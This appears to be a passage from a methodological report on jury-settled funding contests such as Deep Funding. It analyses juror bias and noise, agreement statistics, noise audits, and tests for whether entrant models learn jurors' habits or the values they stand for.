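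### Whether a market removes the bias

Yeung and colleagues argue that a prediction market can be more accurate than the jurors whose verdicts settle it. They expect a small jury's estimates to vary widely and perhaps to be biased. A perfectly informed trader would keep buying or selling a token until its price equaled the true value plus the jurors' expected bias. But if information about the bias isn't public, they argue, traders will price the token at its true value, and the market will act as a "denoisifier" of the jurors' scores. They suggest that a simple way to keep the bias from traders is to choose the jurors late or hide their identities.

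The price, in their model, is what traders expect the token to pay:

price = E[true value | what traders know] + E[bias | what traders know]

The second term disappears only if the traders' best guess about the bias is zero. Traders can be very unsure how biased a jury will be and still expect it to lean one way.

The argument works for the four jurors from the earlier example if they have no shared bias, the considered judgment is the true value, and one juror's verdict will settle the market. The most enthusiastic juror would typically give the compiler 79% and the least enthusiastic 43%. Traders who don't know which juror it will be average over all four and price the compiler's token at about 59 cents, which is much closer to the considered 60% than most of the jurors would get. (The missing cent arises because the token pays a share, and offsets that cancel as log-ratios don't cancel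 exactly when converted into shares.) In this case the market has removed noise, and concealing the jurors helped.

With the shared bias restored, the same calculation gives about 67 cents. Hiding the jurors' names makes no difference, because all four have the bias and a trader needs to know only what jurors are generally like. Traders can learn this from earlier rounds. For example, *Lessons from Building Verdict* reports that the median multiplier in Deep Funding's trial was 5, although the weights that best fitted all the comparisons implied a median of only 1.8.

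The bias does not have to be public knowledge either. A trader who privately discovers it can buy a token for 59 cents that will pay 67 cents on average, and this buying pushes the price up. Another trader who knows the considered judgment and tries to push the price back down will lose money on average. Prediction markets are supposed to reward private information, and they do so even when the information is about the jurors' mistakes.

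The argument by Yeung and colleagues therefore holds for offsets that traders can't foresee and that average out to zero. It also holds for a bias that nobody expects, since traders can't act on it in advance. It fails for a shared bias that even a few well-funded traders expect.

### Keynes's beauty contest

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose choice comes closest to the average preferences of all the competitors. A reader who wants to win ignores their own taste and guesses which faces the others will pick. Because the others do the same, the reader ends up predicting what average opinion expects average opinion to be.

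A jury-settled market is less circular. Jurors don't win anything by agreeing with the traders, so a trader only has to predict what the jurors think. If traders talk one another into doubling the price of the wallet library, the jury may not value it that highly, and those who bought at the higher price would then lose money.

Some proposed markets do without this outside check. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) design one for questions whose answers nobody can verify. The market may close at random after each forecast, and it then pays most participants according to how closely they agreed with the last forecast. They chose the last forecast because the person making it has seen all the earlier ones and so has more information, and they argue that participants do best by reporting honestly.

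*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a self-resolving market as a bubble without fundamental value. It discusses a market on whether psychology experiments would replicate, which the organizers settled at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market correctly predicted about 75% of the outcomes. But the traders had believed that real results would settle their bets, so its success is little evidence of how well a market works when traders know that real results won't settle them.

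Jury-settled markets can still become partly circular, because a trader can sell before the jury reports, and then the price on the day of the sale matters more to them than the verdict. In Keynes's example, it would be foolish for an investor to pay 25 for an asset they think is worth 30 if they expect the market to value it at 20 in three months. This matters more the longer a funding round stays open, at least if there is enough trading for anyone to sell. Jurors who look at the market price before they answer would be another source of circularity.

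Keynes distinguished speculation (forecasting the psychology of the market) from enterprise (forecasting what an asset will earn over its life). In a market settled by a jury, even a patient investor who never sells is forecasting psychology, because the jurors' opinion determines what the asset pays.

### Learning a bias and fitting noise

An entrant can also make the more familiar mistake of treating chance features of a few verdicts as a pattern. If only one juror compared two repositories, and that juror was in a bad mood, a model that copies the answer also learns the effect of the mood. Both failures move the weights away from considered judgment, but more data affects them differently.

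If an entrant with no prior opinion averages n verdicts on the compiler and the library, each from a newly drawn juror, chance adds 0.60/n to the expected error. The shared bias adds 0.16 to the distance from considered judgment, no matter how many verdicts are averaged.

| Verdicts averaged | Expected squared error on a new verdict | Expected squared distance from considered judgment |
|---|---|---|
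| 1 | 1.20 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| No limit | 0.60 | 0.16 |

The entrant who reports the considered judgment has an error of 0.76 regardless of the number of verdicts. The entrant who averages the verdicts has an error of 0.80 with three verdicts and loses, but wins with four. More verdicts make the average a better guide for the funder, but they also mean that the entrant without the bias can't win. The verdicts also have to come from different jurors, because a hundred from the compiler enthusiast would converge on a multiplier of about 5.5.

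Real entrants can learn a bias faster than this, because a bias such as favoring famous projects appears in comparisons across the whole list. An entrant with a few hundred verdicts may know a lot about how jurors respond to fame but very little about any one obscure repository.

Experiments with AI models show the same contrast. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tested what a stronger model, the student, learns from a weaker model's imperfect labels. In one set of tests on science questions, the student could reproduce the weaker model's mistakes exactly and was hardly more accurate than that model. When the researchers replaced those mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. They then added random errors to the labels of a weaker model whose mistakes the student could copy. The student recovered roughly that model's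 original accuracy, so it had filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) found something similar in models learning to add long numbers. The models still performed well when up to 80% of the labels in the final stage of training were random. Their own errors, which followed patterns, did more harm than random errors at a similar rate.

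Held-out tests may not reveal that a model has learned to predict jurors instead of the values they stand for. In an experiment reported in *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025), models appeared to perform well with as many as 25% of their labels wrong, because the labels used to check them contained the same errors. Held-out verdicts from a jury with a shared bias have the same defect. They can expose an entrant that memorized one juror's bad mood, though when the best of many entries is picked, its score is partly luck.

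Fitting noise therefore becomes a smaller problem as verdicts accumulate, but learning a predictable bias should become a larger one as entrants get better at modeling people. The evidence for the second claim is mixed. In the main experiments of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the strongest student models copied their weaker teachers' mistakes less than smaller students did. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* warns that this may not hold for human teachers, because very capable models could be good at imitating people. In an extreme test, each question included the teacher's answer, which made copying trivial. The students then closed about 0.2% of the gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct answers, compared with around 20% in the original tasks.

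Unlike those students, contest entrants also have a reason to copy the jurors' bias. If a strong model judges software too accurately to share that bias, its score suffers, and its builder can improve the score by training it to predict the bias. Builders who decline to do this will tend to lose to competitors who train their models this way.

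## How to measure bias and noise in the verdicts

An entrant can gain more by learning the jurors' habits when those habits are stronger. Organizers can measure some of these habits before anyone submits a model by asking jurors the same questions more than once and seeing which answers change.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this a noise audit. Kahneman became interested in noise while working with an insurance company, which constructed some routine cases and had its underwriters price them, as he recalls in an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). Disagreement is measured as the difference between two underwriters' premiums for the same case, divided by their average, so premiums of $9,000 and $15,000 differ by 50%. The executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The actual difference was about 50%,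 and the executives had no idea that they had a problem, according to an interview with the three researchers in the marketing magazine Contagious.

This audit didn't require anyone to know the correct premium. That suits a funding jury, whose organizers don't know the correct weights, but it also means the audit measures only scatter. If all the underwriters had set the same premium at twice the correct level, the audit would not have detected the error.

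*How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, summarizes the book's three types of scatter. Level noise is the difference between people's average answers, as when one judge hands down longer sentences than another. Pattern noise is the difference in how people respond to particular cases. The third type is occasion noise, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days. Asking for comparisons removes one kind of level noise, because a juror who is equally generous to every repository raises both sides of the ratio and leaves the multiplier unchanged. Jurors can still differ in how extreme their multipliers are. That habit is part of juror-specific bias, as is any stable preference for particular projects.

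### Four tests

An audit of a jury can use four tests. The results of the first three depend only on the parts of a verdict that change between answers.

| Test | What it measures | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Several jurors compare the same two repositories | Juror-specific bias and occasion noise together | Shared bias, framing effects common to all jurors |
| One juror repeats a comparison later | Occasion noise | Shared bias, juror-specific bias, constant framing effects |
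| Jurors see the same comparison in reverse order | The effect of order | Shared bias, juror-specific bias, other framing effects |
| The organizers remove one juror and refit the weights | That juror's influence on the weights | Shared bias, and whether the juror was right |

The first two tests work best together. In the last section's invented example, stable differences between jurors had a variance of 0.35 on the log-ratio scale, and occasion noise had a variance of 0.25. The squared difference between two jurors' verdicts would average 1.20, twice the sum of the two variances. The squared difference between two verdicts from the same juror would average 0.50, twice the occasion noise alone. Halving both figures gives 0.60 and 0.25, and subtracting the second from the first recovers the 0.35. The shared bias of 0.405 is in every verdict, so it would cancel out of every difference whatever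 its size.

### What agreement between jurors means

Between December 2024 and March 2025, 51 jurors gave Deep Funding 611 verdicts. Thirty of them gave 402 verdicts comparing 35 core Ethereum projects. The other 21 gave 209 verdicts comparing 144 software dependencies that were more general, ranging from critical libraries to shell-scripting utilities. Among pairs with exactly two verdicts, the jurors picked the same project as more important, whatever the multiplier, in 63% of the 60 core pairs and 89% of the 28 pairs from the more varied group.

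Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so these percentages look better than they are. The usual correction, which The Unjournal's *Unjournal data update* explains in connection with its reviews of research papers, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With chance agreement at 50%, the corrected figures are 0.26 for the core projects and 0.78 for the varied ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

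Agreement between two jurors also understates how often one juror sides with the pool. Suppose that the pool has a favorite in each pair, and that every juror independently picks it with probability p. Two jurors agree when both pick the favorite or both reject it:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 63% implies a p of about 0.75, and 89% implies about 0.94. So on a typical pair of core projects, about one juror in four would go against the pool's favorite. These estimates are rough. With only 60 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 63% rate runs from about 51% to 74%, so p could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.85.

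The calculation also assumes that p is the same for every pair. But 63% agreement could equally mean that all jurors agree about 26% of the pairs and toss coins over the rest. Under the first account, a larger jury would eventually find a clear favorite in every pair. Under the second, it would find none in about three-quarters of them. Two verdicts per pair can't tell these accounts apart, and neither can three:

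| Jurors per pair | Unanimous if p is about 0.75 for every pair | Unanimous if 26% of pairs are certain and the rest are coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 63% |
| 3 | 45% | 45% |
| 5 | 25% | 31% |
| 10 | 6% | 26% |

An organizer who wants to know which account is closer to the truth should therefore put a few pairs to ten jurors each.

Two other counts of Deep Funding verdicts give similar results. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, Gasquez describes 407 comparisons by 37 jurors, covering 321 different matchups. Jurors were unanimous on 58% of the matchups that more than one of them judged. *Lessons from Building Verdict* reports that 45 jurors made about 650 comparisons in the trial and disagreed 40% of the time about which project should rank higher.

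The three datasets overlap, so their findings aren't independent. They aren't interchangeable either, because the 402 core verdicts are those 30 jurors had given by March 2025, while Gasquez's 407 exclude the verdicts used for the contest's private ranking.

In Gasquez's data, 252 of the 321 matchups, or 78.5%, had only one juror. Spreading verdicts thinly helps to place many repositories on one scale, but it leaves little evidence about how much jurors disagree. Measuring an agreement rate of 63% to within 5 percentage points would take about 360 pairs with two verdicts each, which is roughly as many verdicts as the whole trial collected. Most funders can't afford that, but they can learn more from a small audit by analyzing the log-ratios as well as the choices. Two jurors who answer 2 and 50 agree about which repository wins but disagree widely about the margin.

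### Asking the same juror again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a single available kidney. Participants answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order changed. On controversial cases they changed their answers about 10–18% of the time on average, although some people changed theirs much more often than others.

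That research had fewer than 50 participants in each pool. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise*, followed it with a larger study of 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons. Six of these comparisons appeared twice in every session. People departed from their own usual answer to these six about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved many trade-offs. The researchers started with 1,410 participants and excluded those who failed attention checks or completed too few sessions, so answers from a less diligent group might be noisier.

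Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). That is close to the 37% of core pairs on which two Deep Funding jurors disagreed. Occasion noise could therefore account for much of the disagreement on a jury, though members of the public choosing between hypothetical patients are a poor guide to software experts. Gasquez's checks did not include repeated questions, so they can't show how much of the disagreement in Deep Funding came from occasion noise.

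In other tasks, each person's judgments are consistent, but people disagree with one another. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate how similar pairs of AI responses were, and showed them some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Each annotator's ratings were highly stable, but agreement between annotators about similarity of meaning was only 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, another scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Carelessness can't explain both results, so the annotators must have had different, stable ideas of what counts as similar.

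Occasion noise also limits how well any entrant can do. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's choices and tested it on choices left out of training. One type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable participants than for the 147 most stable.

Repeating a question can change the answer as well as measure its stability. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports that repeated evaluation made people's judgments of morally equivalent cases more consistent. Some participants in the kidney study relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. A juror's second verdict may therefore be better or worse than the first, and it would be a mistake to treat the gap as pure noise. It helps to check whether the changes share a direction. Noise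 should raise multipliers about as often as it lowers them, whereas learning, fatigue or a major software release between sessions may move most jurors the same way.

Organizers can also check existing verdicts for contradictions. Gasquez found no juror who ranked A above B, B above C and C above A, but this is weak evidence of consistency because the median juror made only 12 comparisons. If the pairs are random, 12 comparisons among 45 repositories have only about a 2% chance of including all three pairs from some group of three repositories. The multipliers did contain contradictions. For example, a juror might rate A as 3 times B and B as 2 times C, but A as only 2 times C instead of 6.

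### Reversing the order

Repeating a comparison with the projects in reverse order reduces the number of verdicts needed, but the change in the answer mixes the order effect with occasion noise. The organizers need many such pairs of verdicts to separate the two. Suppose that appearing first adds f to a project's log-ratio. A juror's verdict is then higher by f when A comes first and lower by f when B does, so half the difference between the two verdicts equals f plus noise. Averaging these half-differences across jurors reduces the noise and gives an estimate of f. Half of the jurors should see A first in the earlier session and half should see B first, so that any general drift over time cancels out.

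In the last section's invented figures, appearing first adds a fifth to the multiplier and occasion noise has a variance of 0.25. With these figures, we can learn almost nothing about the order effect from a single reversed pair. We need about 15 pairs before the effect is twice its standard error.

Gasquez found negligible order bias in the Deep Funding data as a whole, although a few jurors seemed to favor one side of the screen. Opposite leanings could cancel in the total, so it makes sense to check jurors individually. But a juror with no leaning will choose the same side at least 9 times out of 12 about 15% of the time. In a jury of 37 people making 12 comparisons each, about five would look biased by chance, so Gasquez is right to call the evidence weak.

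### Removing one juror at a time

The leave-one-juror-out test measures how much the final weights depend on any one person. Gasquez deleted each juror's verdicts in turn, refitted the weights by the contest's method and measured how much they changed. Removing one juror, who had made 17 comparisons, changed the weights by 33.5% on average. Removing the next most influential juror, who had made 23, changed them by only 5.5%, and removing any one of the next three changed them by between 4% and 5%.

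Extreme multipliers explain the first juror's influence, but they don't show that the juror is wrong. In the three-item example from the start of this report, removing the juror who answered 1,024 lowers A's weight from 92% to 73% under squared loss. But if A really is about 1,000 times as important as C, that juror was the only one who knew it. A juror may also have a large influence because nobody else compared certain repositories. The sensible next step is to ask several other jurors to make the influential comparisons, since deleting the juror would assume that the juror was wrong.

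A few verdicts from different jurors sometimes affect the result more than any one juror does. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, tested this on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two AI models' answers. Removing 0.003% of the votes, or 3 in every 100,000, changed the top-ranked model. Trying every set of votes would take too long, so their method estimates each vote's influence with a linear approximation, removes the most influential votes and refits the ranking exactly. Because the refit is exact, any change of leader it finds is real, although it may miss others. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test with expert annotators and carefully written prompts, were notably more robust.

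With a few hundred verdicts, the organizers can remove each one in turn and refit, and they should rescore the entrants each time. If removing one juror changes the winner, the contest has probably not collected enough verdicts to choose between the leading models.

### Why reliable juries can still be biased

A jury can pass all four tests and still have a large shared bias. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. Both panels were reliable. For coherence, the reliability of the average rating was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, where 1 would mean no noise. Yet the two panels' averages were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07 on the four qualities they rated.

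The crowdworkers' ratings weren't random, since the article being summarized explained 11–16% of the variation in them, but the AI system that wrote the summary explained no more than chance would. For the experts, the system explained 18–34%. An AI judge that Narayanan tested had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers, so it would look good or useless depending on which panel it was compared with. Measuring each panel's reliability would not reveal this problem.

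Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right, and they agreed partly because of the procedure. They rated the summaries twice, seeing one another's scores the second time, and their Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. An organizer who lets jurors see each other's answers can expect a similar rise, whether or not the verdicts improve. Agreement is evidence about noise only when jurors answer independently.

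To find a bias that jurors share, the organizers need something from outside the pool, such as a checkable fact or a second pool with different habits. If core developers and application builders each agree within their own group but the two groups disagree, at least one group is biased or the groups value different things. Some shared errors can be detected within a single pool. For example, inflated multipliers can contradict one another. But a consistent preference for famous projects would not show up this way.

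### Disagreement as error or as a difference in values

The audit counts disagreement between jurors as a defect, but some of it may come from differences in values that would survive reflection. Niemerg thinks the 40% disagreement rate in Deep Funding may partly reflect philosophical differences about what Ethereum values, and partly the difficulty of an unfamiliar task. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that disagreement on subjective tasks in general is often worth keeping, but that some of it still comes from mistakes, lapses of attention and ambiguous instructions.

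The gap between 63% and 89% agreement fits both the explanation based on difficulty and the one based on differing values. Noise reverses a close comparison more easily than a lopsided one, and so do modest differences in values. A juror who cares most about security and one who cares most about ease of use will both rank a critical library above a shell utility, but they may still disagree about two well-made Ethereum clients.

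Asking jurors the same questions more than once would provide better evidence. If jurors contradict themselves almost as often as they contradict one another, most of the disagreement is occasion noise. If their answers are stable, the disagreement could come from either values or juror-specific bias, and verdicts alone can't separate the two. Before the comparisons begin, the organizers could ask jurors what they think importance depends on and which tools they use. A juror who says that security matters most should favor secure software across many comparisons, including software they have never used. If the tools a juror uses predict their verdicts better than their stated priorities do, familiarity is the more likely cause.

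Another test is to clarify the question, since some jurors may be rewarding past contributions while others think about future ones. The organizers could ask a random half of the jury to consider only what would break if a repository disappeared, and leave the question open for the other half. If agreement rises from 63% to 85% in the first group (an invented result), many of the jurors had been answering different questions. Any remaining disagreement could come from different beliefs about the software, which jurors' written reasons might reveal. Keswani and colleagues also call for evidence about people's reasons, because even several sessions of data on the kidney choices did not show why an individual's answers changed.

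Whether jurors disagree because of noise or because of their values affects what a funder should do with the average. Suppose half the jurors say a compiler matters 4 times as much as a wallet library, and the other half say the reverse. Averaging their log-ratios gives each project half the money. If the split is noise, equal shares are the best estimate of what the jurors would conclude on reflection, and more verdicts will improve it. But if the split reflects values, no juror believes equal shares are correct. They are a compromise, and collecting more verdicts will only give a more precise measure of the size of each camp.

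## How to tell whether entrants learned the jurors or the values

An audit of the verdicts measures which juror habits entrants could have learned, but not whether a particular entrant learned them. A model can match held-out verdicts because it judges software well, predicts what jurors in general think, has picked up the habits of these particular jurors, or got lucky. The funder wants the model that judges software well, and the score alone doesn't identify it.

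Four tests help:

- Score entrants on verdicts from jurors who are absent from the training data.
- Check whether telling a model which juror is answering improves its predictions.
- Change one irrelevant feature of an item and see whether the model's score for it moves.
- Compare the model's errors with the jurors' own errors, using considered judgments as the standard for both.

New jurors and juror identities can reveal that entrants learned the biases of individual jurors. Finding a bias that the whole pool shares requires one of the other two tests.

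### Jurors the entrants have not seen

This example reuses the earlier invented figures for the compiler and the wallet library: a variance of 0.35 between jurors, occasion noise of 0.25 and a shared bias of 0.405. Suppose one juror makes all the training comparisons that involve compilers. One entrant copies that juror's verdict, another forecasts the pool's average, and a third reports the considered judgment. Their expected squared errors depend on who supplies the test verdicts.

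| Entrant's forecast | Same juror's later verdict | New juror's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the juror's training verdict | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| Pool's average verdict | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Considered judgment | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The copier does best if the same juror supplies the test and worst if a new juror does. The considered judgment does worse than the pool average in both columns, because new jurors from the same pool share the pool's bias.

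The 2025 Deep Funding contest could not run this test cleanly because its organizers divided each juror's verdicts among the training, public and private sets. By the end they had merged the public set into the training data, so entrants should have had about two-thirds of each juror's verdicts, but the split was uneven. The team from Bhutan reports in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* that one juror had eight verdicts in the training data and two in the test, while another had about half in each. A good private score could therefore reflect skill at judging software or familiarity with these jurors.

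Dividing the verdicts this way was defensible because, with so few jurors, holding out whole people could have left the final ranking to one or two eccentric jurors. Entrants could hold out jurors from their own models during development, as Gasquez did. But that tests a method refitted without those jurors, while the submitted weights drew on all of them. For a clean test, the organizers would need to recruit several more jurors after entries close.

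Machine-learning researchers found the same problem in datasets written by small groups of paid workers. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested a language model on examples withheld from training. They withheld either a random set of examples or the same number drawn by taking everything certain workers had written. On science questions written by 84 workers, withholding five workers' questions at a time lowered accuracy by 12 to 23 percentage points compared with the random set. On two other datasets, accuracy fell in only about half of the trials.

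A drop like this could also mean that the hidden workers wrote harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues hid one prolific worker at a time, then moved 10–30% of that worker's examples into the training data. On two of the three datasets, accuracy on the worker's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had done worse because it was unfamiliar with the worker. Organizers can run the same test on a juror whose verdicts are hard to predict. If training on a few of the juror's verdicts makes the rest easier to predict, the model is learning the juror's habits. If it makes no difference, the juror's verdicts may be noisy. The effect is likely to be smaller for a jury, because Geva's workers wrote whole sentences in their own style, while a juror gives only a choice and a number.

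The data split also mattered in the 2026 contest. One task was to divide each repository's credit among the software it depends on, and the organizers published the jury's weights for three repositories. An entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* trained a model on these weights and measured an average error of 0.0029 on randomly hidden rows. When the entrant hid a whole repository and trained on the other two, the error was 0.0151, about five times as large.

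### Whether the juror's identity helps

To find out whether jurors have predictable habits, organizers can fit two models to the same verdicts. One uses only the items' scores, sᵢ and sⱼ. The other adds terms for each juror k:

log rᵢⱼₖ = aₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ) + bₖ(zᵢ − zⱼ) + noise

Here aₖ is how extreme the juror's multipliers tend to be, zᵢ is 1 if item i is a compiler and 0 otherwise, and bₖ is the juror's extra enthusiasm for compilers. If the second model predicts unseen verdicts better than the first, entrants can gain by studying individual jurors. Refitting the second model with the jurors' names shuffled shows whether the improvement comes only from its extra flexibility.

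In Geva's experiments, adding the worker's identity raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on the science questions and from 82.9% to 84.5% on a much larger dataset. A gain of 1.7 points on the third dataset could have been due to chance.

Newer research finds similar patterns where people disagree about the labels. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) concerns the unstated link between two pieces of text, such as cause or contrast. Models trained on individual annotators' labels were best at predicting what each annotator would choose, while a model trained on the majority's labels did poorly. Predicting a person may not take much data. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites work by Kanclerz and colleagues in which a small number of labels per person, on highly controversial texts, was enough to beat a general model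 significantly.

Other results are less encouraging for an entrant who wants to imitate jurors. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports some success in learning how individual annotators label and explain, but with only four recurring annotators in each dataset. Its method needs a substantial history for each person, so it is of little use for a newcomer who has given only a few answers. The model in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) also did best where agreement was low and the data covered annotators densely. Agreement was low among Deep Funding's jurors too, but the data covered them sparsely.

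The identity test can mislead if jurors choose what to judge, because a juror's name is then evidence about the items as well as the person. US district courts avoid this problem by assigning cases to judges at random, which Mahari and Lera (2024) confirmed in *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*. They summarized the precedents that each of 2,394 judges had cited in the first tenth of their cases and used the summaries to predict later rulings. Where the model was most confident, its accuracy exceeded 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Across all rulings, the citations were a significant predictor for only 6–8% of judges.

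Deep Funding's newer jury app lets jurors pick three favorite repositories and reject some others. Deep Funding should therefore run the identity test only on randomly assigned pairs or pairs that several jurors have judged.

Even then, the test measures only what an entrant could learn. If a model takes a juror's name as an input, the organizers can supply the wrong name and see how much worse it does. If the entrant submits only a list of weights, they can check whether the weights best fit the jurors with the most training verdicts, though those jurors may also be the most careful.

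### Changing one feature at a time

A model that gives famous projects high weights may have learned that jurors favor fame, or it may have learned that useful projects become famous. Correlations can't separate the two. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) addresses a similar problem in models that predict which of two AI responses people prefer. The researchers had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature, such as jargon, while keeping others, such as length, roughly the same. They counted how often the preference model chose the rewritten version. They also asked people to judge 100 such pairs for each feature, to see where the model's preferences differed from the human majority's.

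A funder's organizers could test a model by editing the record it reads about a repository. Suppose the model gives the wallet library a weight of 2%, then 3% after the organizers raise only the GitHub star count in its record. The increase is a log-ratio of 0.405, as large as the shared bias in the running example. Some jurors would defend counting stars, so safer edits include reversing the order of two projects or rewording a description without changing the facts.

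The organizers should show the same edits to jurors, with different jurors seeing each version. If an edit moves both the jurors and the model, the model probably shares the jurors' bias. If it moves only the model, the error didn't come from the jurors. If it moves only the jurors, the model has avoided their mistake. A fixed list of weights can't be tested this way, so the organizers would have to require entrants to submit a model that others can run.

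Allan Niemerg's attempt to simulate jurors shows why the comparison with people matters. While building the newer jury app, he had a language model imitate the round's ten most prolific jurors, but found the results lackluster, according to *Lessons from Building Verdict*. The simulated jurors tended to pick the first option and to answer with round multipliers such as 5, regardless of the ratio the underlying weights implied. Human jurors in the earlier trial had shown little order bias overall, so the preference for the first option probably came from the language model. The frequent answers of 5 could be a better imitation than they seem, because the human jurors' median multiplier was also 5. Niemerg abandoned the simulation and had the model start from a separate set of weights instead.

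Simulated jurors in criminal cases also have biases of their own. In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, language models returned guilty verdicts 21% of the time, compared with 49% for people. Faster reporting of the alleged crime made the models more likely to assign guilt but had little effect on people. Imitating jurors with a general-purpose language model may therefore add new errors instead of reproducing the jurors' errors.

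The screen where jurors edit weights can also help explain why a model scores well. In the 2026 task on dependencies, the app showed software maintainers a table of weights that an AI system had already filled in, and they changed the numbers they disagreed with. One entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* reasoned that most jurors would edit only a few values, so they used the AI's weights as the strongest guide to the jury's. In another entrant's model, a dependency's rank in the AI's table accounted for 60% of the measured importance of all 45 features.

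These entrants may have learned the starting weights that the app gave the jurors. The AI's weights could also be good. Several maintainers said the AI had correctly identified the most critical dependencies in nearly every case, but they had already seen its answers. The organizers could test how much the final verdicts depend on the starting weights by giving a random half of the maintainers different ones.

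### Errors measured against considered judgments

The most direct test requires considered judgments on a few dozen comparisons. For comparison k, let eₖ be the jurors' error, meaning their average ordinary log-ratio minus the considered one. Let mₖ be the entrant's error, measured in the same way. The extent to which the entrant reproduces the jurors' errors is

β = Σ eₖmₖ / Σ eₖ²

A β near 1 means that the entrant tends to make the jurors' mistakes at full size. A β near 0 means that its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. Suppose two entrants are each wrong by a factor of 2 on three of four comparisons:

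| Comparison | Jurors' ordinary verdicts | First entrant | Second entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Twice the considered multiplier | Twice | Twice |
| 2 | Twice | Twice | Correct |
| 3 | Correct | Correct | Twice |
| 4 | Half | Half | Twice |

If a doubling counts as 1 and a halving as −1, β is 1 for the first entrant and 0 for the second. The two entrants are equally far from the considered judgments, but the first would win the contest because it matches the ordinary verdicts exactly.

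The errors eₖ and mₖ are both measured against the same considered judgment, so a mistake in that judgment makes the entrant look more like the jurors than it is. The organizers can avoid this by having two panels reach considered judgments separately, then using one panel's for eₖ and the other's for mₖ. They should also use ordinary verdicts that weren't in the training data, or an entrant that memorized noise in that data will appear to have learned a bias.

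Without considered judgments, it is hard to interpret a gap between the jury's weights and another measure of importance. One entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* measured how central each of the 98 repositories was in the network of software dependencies. The entrant used PageRank, which gives a project a high score if other high-scoring projects depend on it. The scores had a rank correlation of −0.13 with the jury's weights, so the entrant concluded that centrality was the wrong signal and dropped it.

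The correlation of −0.13 across 98 repositories is weak evidence that jurors overlook the libraries everything relies on. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.32 to 0.07, so there may be no relationship at all. The entrant's alternative explanation is that jurors gave the highest weights to specifications and to clients, the programs that run the network, and few other repositories depend on those in their code. People use a client directly, so a count of dependents doesn't capture its importance. Jurors may also have left the libraries to a later stage, because Deep Funding passes part of each repository's money on to its dependencies.

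The result would point to bias if jurors raised their ratings of the libraries after learning how many projects depend on them. For example, the cryptographic library blst received only a moderate rating, although 26 projects in the network depend on it. A juror might change their mind on learning that figure, or might already know it and think the library would be easy to replace.

An entry in the contest's originality task raises the same difficulty. Entrants estimated how much of each repository's value came from its own work, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the organizers scored them by absolute error. An entry of all zeros therefore has an average error equal to the jury's average score. *Field Notebook* used this fact to find that the jury's average was about 0.77, while the organizers' baseline averaged 0.51. Raising the whole baseline to match the jury's average cut the error from 0.29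 to 0.14, although the entrant had learned nothing new about any repository.

The same entrant also had four AI agents score the repositories by the contest's definition of originality. After the entrant shifted those scores to average 0.77 as well, the error was 0.18, worse than the adjusted baseline. The jurors may have departed from the definition, or the agents may have applied it badly. The agents' scores were also more spread out, which increases absolute error if the ranking is wrong. Entrants could improve their leaderboard scores by matching the jurors' average, even if that average was too generous.

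### What happened to entrants who studied the jurors

The 2025 entrants who tried to exploit jurors' habits gained little, by their own accounts in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*. The team from Bhutan discovered the contest with about five hours left and began with a simple fit to the verdicts. It then tried ignoring jurors who had answered few questions or contradicted themselves, expecting them to matter less in the test. This made its predictions worse, because there was so little data that even a questionable juror's verdicts helped.

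The team also noticed that repositories that won more comparisons tended to appear in more of them. If the app was favoring important repositories, a frequent winner with few training comparisons probably had some losses in the test set. The team lowered the weights of such repositories, and its predictions got worse again. The team says mistakes in its code may have caused both failures.

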